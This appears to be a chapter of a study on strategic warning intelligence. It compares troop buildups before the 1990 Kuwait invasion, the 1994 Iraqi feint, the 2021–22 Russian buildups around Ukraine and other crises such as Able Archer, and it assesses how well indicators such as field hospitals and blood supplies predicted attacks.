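The date of Saddam's decision limits what analysts could have found out. If he decided to invade before the first division moved, the analysts who thought the buildup was meant to coerce Kuwait were wrong from the start. If he decided only after the Jeddah talks failed, they may have been right in mid-July but wrong about what would happen when Kuwait refused.

Kevin Woods, drawing on captured Iraqi records and interviews with Iraqi officers, found in *The Mother of All Battles* (2008) that Saddam kept the planning within the Republican Guard and a small circle of trusted men. Nizar al-Khazraji, the Iraqi army's chief of staff, said after fleeing the country that he learned of the invasion only after it had happened. A spy on the general staff would therefore have had no invasion plan to report.

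George Piro, the FBI agent who questioned Saddam in prison in 2004, said in a 2008 television interview that Saddam told him he made his final decision to invade because of an insult to Iraqi women, which Kuwait's emir had supposedly made to the Iraqi foreign minister. This would suggest a late and angry decision, but Saddam, as a prisoner, had reason to blame Kuwait, and the story gives no reliable date.

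Before its troops moved, Iraq bought satellite photographs of Kuwait and northern Saudi Arabia from the French company SPOT. American intelligence learned of this only after the invasion. Because Iraq kept the purchase quiet, it was either preparation for an attack or a precaution in case the threat failed. The purchase shows that someone was already thinking about operations in Kuwait, but not that Saddam had decided to invade.

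This evidence best fits a conditional decision. Saddam probably prepared an invasion he was willing to carry out, then waited to see what Kuwait would offer. DIA came close to this view on 31 July, when it wrote that unless Kuwait offered an attractive enough package, Baghdad might take what it could not get by negotiation. Like the CIA's July 1968 estimate on Czechoslovakia, that statement was rightly conditional but gave no probability.

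Western agencies had few ways to learn more. Britain had no secret agents in Iraq, and the Iraqis used landlines and kept careful radio discipline, partly because the Americans had taught them during the war with Iran how to avoid interception. The British defence intelligence review concluded that an army that is ready to attack and protects its communications well can always hide its exact intentions, unless a well-placed human source reveals them.

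### The same road in October 1994

In early October 1994 Iraq moved forces towards Kuwait again, sending two Republican Guard divisions south to join the regular troops already there. Iraq was still under the sanctions the United Nations had imposed after the invasion, and its government was demanding that the Security Council start to lift them. President Bill Clinton quickly ordered an aircraft carrier, more combat aircraft and thousands of soldiers to the region. On 10 October Iraq announced that it would pull the divisions back, and they left without attacking.

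The first reports of this move could have come from July 1990. In both years two Republican Guard divisions headed for the same border, and the same leader needed money and had a public grievance. An analyst who looked only at the divisions would have had no way to tell the cases apart, and two similar movements with opposite outcomes show how little such a movement reveals by itself. (Later sections take up other buildups that ended without war.)

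In 1990 many American officials had found an invasion of Kuwait almost unthinkable, but in 1994 nobody could. By then the US Army also kept tanks and other equipment in Kuwait, which soldiers could fly in to collect. This made it quicker and cheaper to send forces as a precaution, so Clinton could do so without waiting to find out whether Saddam was bluffing.

This fast response makes the case harder to interpret. Saddam may have wanted only to draw attention to the sanctions, or he may have meant to attack if nobody reacted, as nobody had in July 1990. The confrontation ended in about a week, which left little time for the slow buildup of supplies that would have helped distinguish a bid for attention from preparations for attack. If the move was a threat, it failed, because the Security Council kept the sanctions and forbade Iraq to send those units south again. In November Iraq formally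 recognized Kuwait's border.

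## Russia, 2021–2022: the buildup around Ukraine

Russia massed troops near Ukraine twice within a year. The first buildup, in March and April 2021, ended with an announced withdrawal. The second began that autumn and ended with the invasion of 24 February 2022. Russia used some of the same equipment both times, and the buildups were much closer together than Iraq's two moves towards Kuwait, which were four years apart with a war in between.

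Russia had seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and then backed an armed revolt in the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine, where low-level fighting continued. It objected to Ukraine's growing ties with NATO and in December 2021 demanded, among other things, that the alliance never admit Ukraine.

### Spring 2021

From late March 2021, people living near Russian roads and railways posted videos of tanks, artillery and air defence systems heading for the border. *Russia's Coercive Diplomacy* (Lee, 2021) reports that American officials counted 48 battalion tactical groups and about 80,000 troops, while Ukrainian officials expected the total to reach 120,000 troops and more than 56 groups. A battalion tactical group is a temporary unit of roughly 750 soldiers with its own artillery, air defence, engineers and supplies. Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, said the army had 168 of them.

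Most of these troops were already near the border before the buildup, because Russia had created new divisions and headquarters there after 2014. *The Russian and Ukrainian Spring 2021 War Scare*, written by a Ukrainian analyst for the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the number there before the buildup at almost 87,000. If the total then rose to between 100,000 and 120,000, Russia added only 13,000 to 33,000. The American figure of 80,000 is lower than this starting level, so the counts probably covered different areas or kinds of troops.

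On 13 April Shoigu said that Russia had moved two armies and three airborne formations to the west. CSIS considered this a deliberate exaggeration, because two full armies alone would have added at least 40,000 troops.

American intelligence judged a large invasion unlikely because, according to Lee, Russia had not brought forward the spare parts, field hospitals, ammunition and other supplies it would need. Yet Russia had brought some of them. The Conflict Intelligence Team, Russian researchers who work from public photographs and videos, found pictures of a tent with red crosses at a camp near Voronezh. The defence intelligence company Janes also reported a field hospital there (Peterson, 2021, *Russian Military Builds Field Camps Near Ukraine Border, Intel Groups Report*). Bullock and Cranny-Evans (2021), writing for Janes, identified what was probably an engineer regiment moving to Crimea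 with river-crossing equipment.

An analyst using only a checklist would have ticked "field hospital" and "bridging equipment" in both April 2021 and February 2022. The American judgment depended instead on quantity. The main Voronezh camp had room for about 3,000 troops, and one hospital for a camp of that size is consistent with an exercise.

The Conflict Intelligence Team did not believe that this was an exercise, and thought the troops around Voronezh were in an offensive position. It added that the Kremlin would also have placed its troops where they looked threatening if it only wanted to put pressure on Kyiv and Washington. Clark (2021), in *Russia in Review*, judged on 1 April that military action was probably not imminent and that the main target of the pressure was Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. CSIS thought Moscow was mainly addressing the new American president, Joe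 Biden. If so, the threat may have had some effect, because his administration considered a $100 million package of defensive weapons for Ukraine that spring but did not go ahead with it.

On 22 April, after a landing exercise in Crimea with about 10,000 troops, Shoigu declared the drills a success and ordered the units home by 1 May. Two weeks later American officials said that only a few thousand had left. In June Ukraine put the number withdrawn at 12,000. A withdrawal of that size would have brought the force roughly back to its size before the buildup, so the figure was less alarming than it sounds.

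### The equipment that stayed behind

The Polish research institute OSW (2021) reported that the soldiers of Russia's 41st Army went home to Siberia but left their weapons and vehicles at the Pogonovo training ground near Voronezh. Shoigu said the army would need the equipment in September for Zapad-2021, that year's large exercise with Belarus. This was plausible, because hauling tanks to Siberia and back for one summer is expensive. But leaving the equipment there also meant that Russia could restore this part of the force by sending only the soldiers, who attract much less attention on a train than tanks do.

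Shoigu had said the equipment would return to Siberia after Zapad. In late October Janes (2021) saw it leaving Pogonovo but could not yet tell why. DFRLab's *How Russia is placing troops and equipment near the Ukraine border* (2021) traced a large amount of the 41st Army's equipment to Yelnya, in western Russia, about 170 kilometres from the Ukrainian border.

Outsiders can check a claim that troops are present for an exercise, because the troops should leave after a set date. The 41st Army's equipment should have been back in Siberia by November, but it had not returned. British officials noticed that important units had also stayed in Belarus after the Zapad exercise, with large stocks of ammunition, according to the academic study *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024).

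### Comparing the two buildups

In December 2021 the Washington Post reported on an American intelligence document which estimated that 70,000 Russian troops were near Ukraine and forecast up to 175,000, in 100 battalion tactical groups, early the next year. T-Intelligence (2022), a blog, collected counts of 40 such groups in late November and 54 on 17 January. Stars and Stripes (2022) reported 83 on 4 February, about half of all the groups Russia had, with more on the way. On 17 February the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, put the number of troops at more than 150,000, in remarks that the 315th Airlift Wing published.

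Russia also brought in supplies and support units. CNN reported in December that Russia was setting up medical units and fuel supplies that could sustain a long war, a report that Bertrand, Liebermann and Chance repeated the following month in *US officials*. On 31 January, new videos showed pontoon bridge units arriving in Belarus, according to DFRLab's *Russian War Report*. Axios' *Satellite images show increased Russian military buildup near Ukraine* (2022) reported on 11 February that two analysts had spotted what looked like field hospitals. Photographs in RFE/RL's *Satellite Photos Show Bolstering Of Russian Forces And Supplies Around Ukraine* showed a new field hospital at Belgorod, near the border, by 21 February.

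People who followed the troop trains on social media also reported units of the National Guard, Russia's internal security force, moving towards the border in February.

| | March–April 2021 | Autumn 2021–February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | By mid-April, 100,000–120,000 on the Ukrainian count, with almost 87,000 there beforehand, according to CSIS | 70,000 in December, according to Gustafson and colleagues; more than 150,000 on 17 February, according to the 315th Airlift Wing |
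| Battalion tactical groups | 48 on the American count and over 56 expected on the Ukrainian one, according to Lee | 40 in late November, according to T-Intelligence; 83 on 4 February, according to Stars and Stripes |
| Ammunition | Too little near the border for an invasion, in the American judgment that Lee reports | Large stocks left in Belarus after September's Zapad exercise, according to Gustafson and colleagues |
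| Field hospitals | One near Voronezh by 8 April, according to Peterson | Several apparent ones by 11 February, according to Axios; a new one at Belgorod on 21 February, according to RFE/RL |
| Bridging | River-crossing engineers probably in Crimea by 14 April, according to Bullock and Cranny-Evans | Pontoon units in Belarus on 31 January, according to DFRLab |
| Fuel | Little public evidence of stockpiling | Supplies for a long war reported in December, according to Bertrand and colleagues |
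| National Guard | No prominent reports | Units reported on the move in February |
| Duration | About a month | About four months |

Ukraine had estimated that the Russian formations permanently based near the border could form 28 battalion tactical groups. If the American counts included those 28, Russia had added about 20 groups in the spring of 2021 and about 55 by early February 2022.

The deployment of the National Guard may be the most telling indicator in the table, although the evidence for it before the war was thin. The Guard includes riot police, whom an army needs to control occupied towns but not for a field exercise or a bombardment. They could have been part of a bluff, but they would have added little to one because few people would notice them among so many tanks. After the invasion began, a column of riot police from Siberia was among the first Russian units that Ukraine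 destroyed near Kyiv.

### The drills in Belarus and the claimed withdrawal

On 18 January 2022 Russia announced that it was sending troops from its far east to Belarus for an exercise called Allied Resolve. *Russia moves more troops westward amid Ukraine tensions* (Isachenkov, 2022) reports that the troops were to arrive by 9 February and train from 10 to 20 February. Russia's deputy defence minister said the two countries needed to practise concentrating Russia's whole military strength in the west. CSIS's *Russia's Gamble in Ukraine* put the Russian contingent at 30,000 to 35,000.

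This explanation was hard to disprove in advance. Armies have legitimate reasons to practise moving forces across a continent, and the United States had planned a similar exercise, Defender-Europe 20. But the drill also gave Russia a public reason to place a large force north of Kyiv. On 20 February, when the exercise was due to end, Belarus's defence minister announced that the two armies would keep training together, citing the fighting in the Donbas. Russian troops crossed into Ukraine from Belarus four days later.

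On 15 February, Russia's defence ministry announced that some units had finished their drills and were going home, and it released video of departing tanks. Janes (2022) found the footage inconclusive because some clips showed tanks boarding railway wagons and others showed them returning to their camp. It also found that Russian forces had left their camps for positions much closer to the border. An empty camp can mean either a withdrawal or the last move before an attack, so analysts have to find out where the vehicles went. According to PBS, NATO allies accused Russia of adding as many as 7,000 troops while claiming to withdraw.

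In April 2021 Shoigu made the force sound larger than it was, and Russia later suggested that up to 200,000 troops took part in Zapad, a figure that Gustafson and colleagues consider grossly inflated. In February 2022, by contrast, Russia pretended that the force was shrinking. A leader has a reason to exaggerate his strength when he wants to frighten a neighbour and to play it down when he is about to attack. The change was therefore some evidence of a coming attack, but not strong evidence, as with the softer Soviet press in August 1968. Russia had publicized the deployment to Belarus only a month earlier, and a leader making a threat may also announce a withdrawal to keep talks going.

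### The blood report of 28 January

On 28 January 2022, three unnamed American officials told Reuters that Russia had moved blood supplies close to Ukraine. *Russia moves blood supplies near Ukraine, adding to U.S. concern, officials say* (2022) was the first public report of the movement. The Pentagon had already mentioned "medical support" in the buildup, but not blood. The officials would not say exactly when the United States had detected the movement, though two said it was within recent weeks. The story did not give a quantity or name a place.

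Ben Hodges, a retired American lieutenant general, told Reuters that the blood "doesn't guarantee that there's going to be another attack", but that Russia would not launch one without it. Missing supplies had been the main American reason for not expecting an invasion the previous April, so if the blood had arrived, one reason for doubt was gone. Hodges somewhat overstated the point by treating blood as necessary, since some attackers go ahead without it.

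The next day two senior American defence officials confirmed the story to CNN. One cautioned that blood was not an absolute indicator of an invasion and was only one of many things the United States was watching, according to Bertrand and colleagues.

Hanna Maliar, Ukraine's deputy defence minister, said that the report was untrue and that such news was meant to spread panic. Euromaidan Press' *Reports about Russian blood supplies on Ukraine border may be psyops* quotes a fuller statement, in which the defence ministry justified the denial by saying that no official source in a partner country had confirmed the report and that Ukraine's own monitoring had not recorded any such activity.

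The first reason was fair at the time, but it no longer held after 17 February, when Austin said publicly that Russia was stocking up on blood (Stewart, Siebold and Emmott 2022). The second was weak from the start, because Ukraine could easily have missed blood stored in military refrigerators inside Russia. The Ukrainian government also had an economic reason to calm people. A White House official complained to CNN that Zelensky was playing down the danger while asking for hundreds of millions of dollars in weapons to defend against it.

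Independent confirmation that blood was moved is hard to find. DFRLab wrote that satellite images and videos indicated the movement of blood, but such images can show a medical truck but not its contents. The public evidence therefore consists mainly of statements by one government, which had more evidence than it could publish.

Under American rules, red cells can be stored for at most six weeks, so any that had reached the front by 28 January would have expired by 11 March. Unless Russia kept sending more, it had stocked up either for a war that would start within weeks or for a threat that would be most convincing in those weeks. Austin, a former general, said that nobody takes such steps when "getting ready to pack up and go home". That is a good argument against an exercise about to end, but not against a coercive buildup. Under the invented figures in the earlier example, blood supplies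 are twice as likely to be present before an attack as in a coercive buildup. An analyst who had already ruled out an exercise and put the chance of attack at 40 per cent would therefore have raised it to 57 per cent.

### Why Washington and London expected an invasion

The American and British governments had much more evidence than photographs. According to Gustafson and colleagues, American officials later said that their intelligence had penetrated Russia's political and military leadership and obtained its plans in "extraordinary detail". By October 2021 it pointed to a major attack. It also indicated that the Russians thought they could take Kyiv in 72 hours. In January 2022 Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, said that Russia's intelligence services were recruiting current and former Ukrainian officials to take over the government.

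Grabo warned that a stolen plan may have been planted, but outsiders could check this one against Russia's troop movements. In December the United States forecast about 100 battalion tactical groups, and over the next two months the count rose from 40 to 83. Russia would not have moved 43 more groups across the country just to make a planted document look genuine. The photographs and the secret sources were also largely independent of each other, so it was unlikely that Russia was faking both.

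This argument does not rule out a threat, since a state serious about coercion might have deployed the same forces. American officials seem to have recognized this. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in December that Putin had not yet decided, and officials still thought so in early February. They changed their view in the last week before the invasion. RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* notes that the United States then had intelligence that Russian commanders had been ordered to proceed. On 18 February Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to attack.

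The American warnings were weakest on timing. Gustafson and colleagues record that officials thought an attack likely on 20 January, and that Biden told allies it could come on 16 February. Each date passed without an attack, which gave sceptics another reason to doubt the warnings.

### Why Kyiv, Paris and Berlin did not

The doubters had a strong military argument, which was that the Russian force looked too small for a full invasion. In late January Oleksiy Reznikov, Ukraine's defence minister, counted about 112,000 Russian troops on the border, or 130,000 with the navy and air force. He said that little had changed since the previous spring, apart from the situation in Belarus. Maliar said that the force was not yet large enough for a full offensive. According to an analysis for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Russia had about 127,000 troops against a reported 125,000 Ukrainian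 troops in eastern Ukraine alone, and an invasion force could be expected to be at least three times as large, or about 380,000.

Zagorodnyuk, Frolova and colleagues at the Center for Defense Strategies reached a similar conclusion in *Can Ukraine really be invaded?* on 12 February. They considered an attack on Kyiv very unlikely, but thought that Russia would very probably step up the fighting in the Donbas. Zagorodnyuk was a former Ukrainian defence minister, so he knew both armies well.

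There were also strong political reasons to doubt that Russia would invade. Thierry Burkhard, France's chief of defence staff, later said that French analysts had thought conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. The pressure was already hurting Ukraine. Zelensky complained that talk of war was causing panic in the markets, and one estimate put the damage at over $15 billion. A Western official cited in the Washington Post warned that the Ukrainian government might fall even without a full invasion. If Putin could bring it down by threats, he had little reason to start a war.

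The doubters were right about much of this. The force was too small to take Kyiv, and the war did Russia enormous harm. By August 2023, American officials privately put Russian casualties at 300,000, including 120,000 dead. But the doubters wrongly assumed that Putin saw the same facts and would act on them. Israel had reasoned the same way about Egypt in 1973.

The Americans overrated the Russian army and expected Kyiv to fall within days. This error made an invasion look more sensible than it was, which made the correct warning easier to believe. France better judged the losses a war would likely bring but underestimated the chance that it would happen. A good forecast depended on knowing how strong Putin thought his army was, and the October intelligence about taking Kyiv in 72 hours showed this.

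The disagreement was often about the scale of an attack. French military intelligence regarded an invasion as one of Russia's options, but thought Russia would wait for better weather. The French changed their assessment only on the evening before the attack. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, said in late January that Russia was prepared to attack but had not decided to, and that thousands of scenarios remained possible. He was in Ukraine for talks when the invasion began, and German special forces had to extract him, according to Der Spiegel.

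Ukrainian commanders expected the fighting to start in the Donbas and took the troops in Belarus for a diversion. They also thought the ground north of Kyiv was bad for an offensive. As a result, the Russians at first outnumbered the defenders there by 12 to 1. The sceptics had used the overall ratio between the two armies, which was much more even and so did not show this risk.

Zelensky had other reasons for reassuring the public, so his reassurances don't reliably show what Kyiv believed. He said later that chaos before an invasion would have helped the Russians, since people flee a country in chaos. But an intelligence adviser close to him said that he had thought until the last moment that Putin was bluffing. General Valery Zaluzhny, the Ukrainian commander-in-chief, wanted to mobilize faster, but political leaders held him back.

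### What the physical evidence added

The physical evidence was most useful for telling the second buildup from the first. In April 2021 American analysts correctly concluded from the missing supplies that a large invasion was unlikely. By February 2022 most of those supplies had arrived.

This kind of evidence was less useful for distinguishing an attack from a threat. Independent analysts reached opposite conclusions from much the same public images. Estonia's foreign intelligence service was probably as accurate as the evidence allowed. It reported that Russia would be ready for a full-scale attack from the second half of February and would then need only a political decision.

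Physical signs of the attack itself came late. On 18 February, tanks and other vehicles in Crimea were in convoy formation, according to RFE/RL's *Latest Satellite Photos Show Increased Russian Military Activity Near Ukraine*. By then the US government had intelligence about the orders, so the photographs mostly confirmed what it already believed.

Governments also used commercial satellite photographs to argue their case in public, because anyone can look at them, while a government can seldom publish what a spy has told it. General Jim Hockenhull, who ran British defence intelligence at the time, later described public sources as a screen on which his staff could project their assessments of Russia. Making the case publicly helped the United States and Britain prepare sanctions and justify sending anti-tank weapons. It did not convince the French and German governments, which accepted that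 the tanks were there but disagreed with the United States and Britain about what Putin would do with them.

Reports about supplies were a better guide to whether Russia was preparing to attack than to how long it could fight. In December, CNN's sources described fuel and medical support for a long war, but Gustafson and colleagues found that Russia's logistic preparations were insufficient for more than about four days of operations. The army may have had the stocks but been unable to move them forward, or CNN's sources may have overestimated them.

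### Soldiers who thought they were on exercise

Many Russian soldiers captured in the first days of the war said they had believed they were on an exercise until they crossed the border, or until a few hours before. Although prisoners have an obvious reason to say this, it was probably true of a large part of the force, because so many said it and Russian units were so badly prepared. Gustafson and colleagues note that the invasion surprised even members of the Russian government and armed forces.

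Before the war, a soldier who told his family that he was on exercise was no use as evidence, even if he was sincere, because he would have said the same thing whether or not an attack was coming. The same goes for a spy in an ordinary brigade or an intercepted call between two captains. An exercise cover story works best when the soldiers believe it, because then nobody has to lie. It is harder to maintain among supply staff, who have to send real blood and ammunition to the front even if nobody tells them why.

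The secrecy also hurt the Russian army. Egypt's officers learned late about the 1973 attack, but their army had practised the crossing for years. Russian officers had hours to prepare for an advance on a large, defended capital, and some of their soldiers had packed dress uniforms for a victory parade. This lack of preparation came partly from the secrecy and partly from Russia's belief that Ukraine would hardly fight, but to outsiders it looked like a reason to doubt that Russia would attack.

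## How well the indicators have worked

The crises over Czechoslovakia, Kuwait and Ukraine all ended in invasion. A fair test of the indicators must also include crises that ended without one and alarms about attacks that nobody was planning.

### Manchuria, 1945

The Japanese came closer than most defenders to predicting the date of the attack. They concluded from Soviet rail traffic that an attack could come at any time after 1 August 1945. The CIA's *Kwantung Army Intelligence Reports on the USSR* (1945), a translation of reports by Japan's army in Manchuria, confirms that they were watching closely. In June the army estimated how much Soviet strength had moved east since 20 February and reported separately on what the shipments contained.

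The Soviet attack still surprised the Japanese. Eaton (1976), in *The Soviet Invasion of Manchuria, 1945*, noted that many of the usual signs of a coming war were already there, because the Soviet Union had been fully mobilized for years to fight Germany and Soviet and Japanese forces had long faced each other across the border. Moscow also kept full diplomatic relations with Tokyo until it declared war on 8 August. It attacked a few hours later, on 9 August Manchurian time. Its main force crossed desert and mountains with tanks in front, which the Japanese did not expect. Hanada, in *The Japanese Army's Intelligence Activities against the Soviet Union as Information Warfare*, adds that Japan had built spy networks in Manchuria but made too little use of them to predict the attack, because their reports were hard to verify.

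A Soviet military writer whom Eaton cites put Japanese losses at more than 677,000, most of them prisoners, against about 32,000 on the Soviet side. This was partly because the Japanese force was in poor condition and short of heavy equipment. Zorikhin disputes that the Japanese collapsed, arguing that they met the offensive in an organized way and withdrew to prepared lines under a pre-war plan. On either account, the Japanese had correctly judged when the Soviet army would be ready but lacked the forces to make much use of that knowledge.

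### The Soviet families, October 1973

The leaders of Egypt and Syria had told Moscow that war was close, and on the night of 4 October 1973 Soviet aircraft began collecting the families of Soviet advisers from both countries. Israeli intelligence knew about the flights by the next morning, more than 24 hours before the attack.

Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, gave the government several possible explanations. The Soviets might know of an Arab attack, fear an Israeli one, or have quarrelled with their hosts. A quarrel was believable because Sadat had expelled most of his Soviet advisers the year before. Zeira still considered war unlikely.

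The quarrel was a poor explanation, since the advisers in Syria stayed while their wives and children left. Fear of an Israeli attack was a better explanation, but it was the one Israelis were least able to judge, because they knew they weren't planning an attack and had to guess what Moscow believed. An ordinary autumn exercise could not explain the flights at all, so the evacuation should have ended the theory that Egypt was only training, even if it could not prove that Egypt would attack.

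Israel put its regular forces on their highest alert on 5 October but did not call up the reserves until the next morning. In Washington, the Watch Committee that Grabo worked for met on 6 October, after the fighting had begun, and reported no hard evidence of a major coordinated offensive.

### India and Pakistan, 1986–87 and 2001–02

In the winter of 1986–87 India held an exercise called Brasstacks in the Rajasthan desert, near the Pakistani border. Estimates of its size run from about 150,000 troops to more than twice that. Pakistan's leaders feared that the exercise was cover for an attack that could cut their country in two. They kept their reserve forces in the field after Pakistan's winter exercises ended, then moved them towards the Indian state of Punjab, where a Sikh insurgency was under way. India saw strong forces arriving opposite a vulnerable state and rushed troops there in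 January. On 4 February negotiators agreed to start pulling the forces back.

India and Pakistan each took steps that it regarded as precautions but that the other could count as preparations for attack. Brasstacks was probably a false alarm, though some retired Indian officers have claimed that the army chief, Krishnaswamy Sundarji, hoped to provoke a war. In 1991 the two countries agreed to notify each other of large exercises.

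India's mobilization of 2001–02 is a harder case for anyone who treats costly preparations as a sign of coming attack. After gunmen attacked the Indian parliament on 13 December 2001, India blamed groups based in Pakistan and sent about half a million troops to the border. The army cancelled leave, brought ammunition forward and laid mines across large areas of farmland, and Pakistan mobilized in response. In May 2002 gunmen killed more than 30 people at an Indian army camp in Kashmir, many of them soldiers' relatives, and war seemed close. The American and British governments urged their citizens to leave India.

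India did not invade, and began to withdraw in October after spending well over a billion dollars and suffering hundreds of casualties from mines and accidents. An analyst with a list of indicators would have been right to rule out an exercise, because armies don't mine their own country's fields for an exercise, but wrong to treat an attack as nearly certain. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, promised during the crisis to stop militants from crossing into Indian-controlled Kashmir, so India got at least part of what it wanted by threatening to attack. India's leaders may also have come close to ordering an attack, which would make this another conditional decision.

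### RYAN and Able Archer, 1981–83

The Soviet Union ran its own indicator watch, called RYAN after the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". *A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA study, says the new programme accompanied an alert in 1981, when Soviet intelligence services began looking for American preparations for a surprise nuclear strike. Live Science's *Able Archer* quotes an American colonel, Robert Hamilton, who traced the programme to the trauma of 1941, when Soviet intelligence failed to anticipate the German invasion.

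The list included some poor indicators. According to the Nuclear Museum, the KGB considered a sharp change in the number of lit windows at night and the price of blood at donor centres credible signs of a coming nuclear attack. A count of lit windows means little without a baseline, and British blood donors were unpaid, so there was no price to watch.

In February 1983 Moscow told its station chiefs that RYAN was now "of particularly grave importance" and that they must keep a "continual watch", according to a cable quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The cable was supplied by Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB colonel who was spying for Britain. By his account, because Moscow had asked for alarming reports, officers in London sent them without believing them. Moscow could then take the reports as confirmation of its fears.

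In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which headquarters staffs practised procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Few troops moved. Gordievsky said that during the exercise Moscow wrongly told its stations that American bases were on alert, and gave preparations for a first strike as one possible explanation. The National Security Archive (2018), a research group in Washington, cites Soviet sources on the military response, which included round-the-clock readiness and a halt to all flights except intelligence flights.

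Western indicator lists also include a halt to routine flying, so American analysts then had to decide whether the Soviet Union was preparing for war. President Reagan weighed a "rather stunning array of indicators" from the scare (quoted in National Security Archive, 2013). By then each government was treating the other's precautions as possible signs of attack, as India and Pakistan would three years later.

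Researchers still disagree about how frightened Moscow was. Some observers dismissed the scare as Soviet disinformation, but *A Cold War Conundrum* judges that genuine fear was closer to the truth. Jones (2013) concluded that the documents collected in *The 1983 War Scare* pointed to both bluster and real worry. The historian Simon Miles later used Warsaw Pact archives to argue that Able Archer never brought the two sides close to war. The National Security Archive concedes that there is no evidence of an "imminent" Soviet launch but maintains that the risk of war by miscalculation had grown.

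These views are easier to reconcile if one separates two claims. There is good evidence that Soviet intelligence spent years looking for signs of a surprise attack and that its leaders thought war more likely than before. The evidence that those leaders mistook this exercise for the start of an attack is far weaker, and much of it comes from Gordievsky.

### The scores

The table includes two other alarms. Grabo recalled that in the autumn of 1968 the people most surprised by the invasion of Czechoslovakia became the most worried that Romania would be next, although there was almost no sign of Soviet troops gathering on its border. In 1969 some American officers expected a Soviet attack on China. In the table, "discounted" means that the main government concerned saw important preparations and explained them away.

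| Crisis | What observers saw | How they judged it | What followed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manchuria, 1945 | Months of military rail traffic | Attack possible from 1 August | Attack on 9 August, local time | Right about readiness, surprised by the attack |
| Czechoslovakia, 1968 | Divisions, reservists, civilian trucks | Mostly as pressure | Invasion | Discounted |
| Romania, 1968 | Almost no buildup | Invasion feared | No attack | False alarm |
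| Soviet–Chinese border, 1969 | Gradual Soviet buildup | Some expected an attack within a month | No attack | False alarm for some |
| Egypt and Syria, 1973 | Massed forces, Soviet families leaving | War unlikely | Attack | Discounted |
| Able Archer, 1983 | A nuclear release drill | Some Soviet fear, of disputed depth | Exercise ended | False alarm, of disputed size |
| Brasstacks, 1986–87 | A very large exercise | Pakistan feared an attack | Agreed withdrawal | Probably a false alarm |
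| Kuwait, 1990 | Eight divisions, supplies, then guns moving up | Mostly as a bluff or a limited threat | Invasion | Discounted |
| Kuwait, 1994 | Two divisions moving south | Attack possible | US reinforcement, Iraqi withdrawal | Cannot be scored |
| India, 2001–02 | Full mobilization, mines, cancelled leave | War feared | Withdrawal after ten months | Right about readiness, intent unclear |
| Ukraine, spring 2021 | Troops, but few supplies | US: large invasion unlikely | Partial withdrawal | Right |
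| Ukraine, 2021–22 | Troops, hospitals, bridging, reported blood | US and UK: invasion; Kyiv, Paris and Berlin: mostly threat or limited attack | Invasion | Right in Washington and London, discounted elsewhere |

Five of these twelve crises ended in attack. In all five, someone on the defending side or among its allies had seen preparations that were hard to explain as a drill. Of the other seven, only India in 2001–02 clearly involved such preparations on the same scale, and India was not holding an exercise. The indicators therefore worked well for showing that a buildup was more than an exercise, but much less well for predicting whether a real buildup would end in war.

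The alarms over Romania and Able Archer, by contrast, arose without a large army on the border, and the fear came mainly from earlier events. An invasion had just surprised the Americans when they became alarmed about Romania, and the Soviet services still remembered 1941 at the time of Able Archer. Grabo noticed that after a surprise, an agency starts reporting scraps of information that it would normally have ignored. Analysts who do this are lowering their standard of evidence, usually without saying so.

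### Absent, unseen or discounted

Analysts watching for indicators can miss an attack because the attacker never took the expected step, because nobody saw it, or because somebody saw it and explained it away. Each of these failures needs a different remedy.

Many of the classic indicators were absent before Israel bombed Iran in June 2025 and, to a lesser extent, before Syria attacked in 1973. The attackers didn't need those preparations, so more photography wouldn't have found them. The remedy is a list of indicators written for that kind of attack.

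Preparations can go unseen, as they did in 1962, when nobody saw the Soviet troops leave for Cuba. More careful reasoning would have helped the analysts only a little, because they needed more evidence. Grabo mentions a study that later applied Bayes' theorem to the evidence available before American aircraft photographed the missiles. In mid-September the odds were more than 3 to 1 against there being strategic missiles in Cuba, and by the end of the first week of October they were still only even.

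Israel's treatment of the Soviet evacuation is the clearest example of discounting. Zeira already accepted that the troops were there and the families were leaving, so more photographs would not have changed his mind. He needed someone to make him compare how likely the flights were under each of his explanations, and to ask him what evidence would persuade him that war was coming.

Grabo thought that warnings usually fail because of poor analysis, not poor collection. The table seems to support her, since Czechoslovakia, the 1973 war and Kuwait were all mainly failures of judgment. But the share of failures due to dismissed evidence is probably smaller than it appears, because investigators start with the files, which contain only what somebody collected. They may never learn of a preparation that nobody saw, while one that somebody noted and dismissed looks damning once the war has started.

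Governments also tend to respond to surprise attacks by reorganizing, whatever went wrong. Grabo complained that inquiries rarely proposed anything else new. A new office might improve collection, but it would not have helped much with Kuwait in 1990. Charles Allen already had an office and the right photographs, and he correctly predicted the invasion, but few senior officials believed him.

### What a list of famous surprises leaves out

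Indicators look better in histories of surprise attacks than they would in daily use. Suppose 100 large buildups have occurred and ten ended in attack. Field hospitals appeared before nine of the ten attacks, and also in 18 of the other 90 buildups. An analyst who sees field hospitals should then put the chance of attack at 9 in 27, or 33 per cent.

Now suppose that historians write about all ten attacks but only the two most frightening buildups that did not end in attack, both of which had field hospitals. A reader of those twelve histories finds field hospitals in eleven buildups, nine of which ended in attack, so he would put the chance of attack when there is a field hospital at 82 per cent. The histories are accurate, but he learns almost nothing from them about the 88 buildups that nobody wrote up.

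Successful warnings distort the record in the opposite direction. If a warning leads the defender to reinforce and the attacker gives up, the episode is recorded as a false alarm. Suppose warnings had prevented four of the nine attacks preceded by hospitals. Hospitals would then have preceded attacks in only five of 27 buildups, or 19 per cent, even though they were just as good a sign of the attackers' plans. Grabo noted that intelligence performs its greatest service in such cases and will probably never be able to prove it. Kuwait in 1994 may be one of them, but nobody can show what Saddam would have done without the American reinforcement.

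Davis of the CIA wrote in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance* (2002) that neither the agency's analysts nor their critics keep a scorecard of successful strategic warnings, so analysts learn mostly from failures. His list of major failures includes Czechoslovakia and Kuwait, but Steury, the CIA historian, later counted Czechoslovakia as a case of ample warning.

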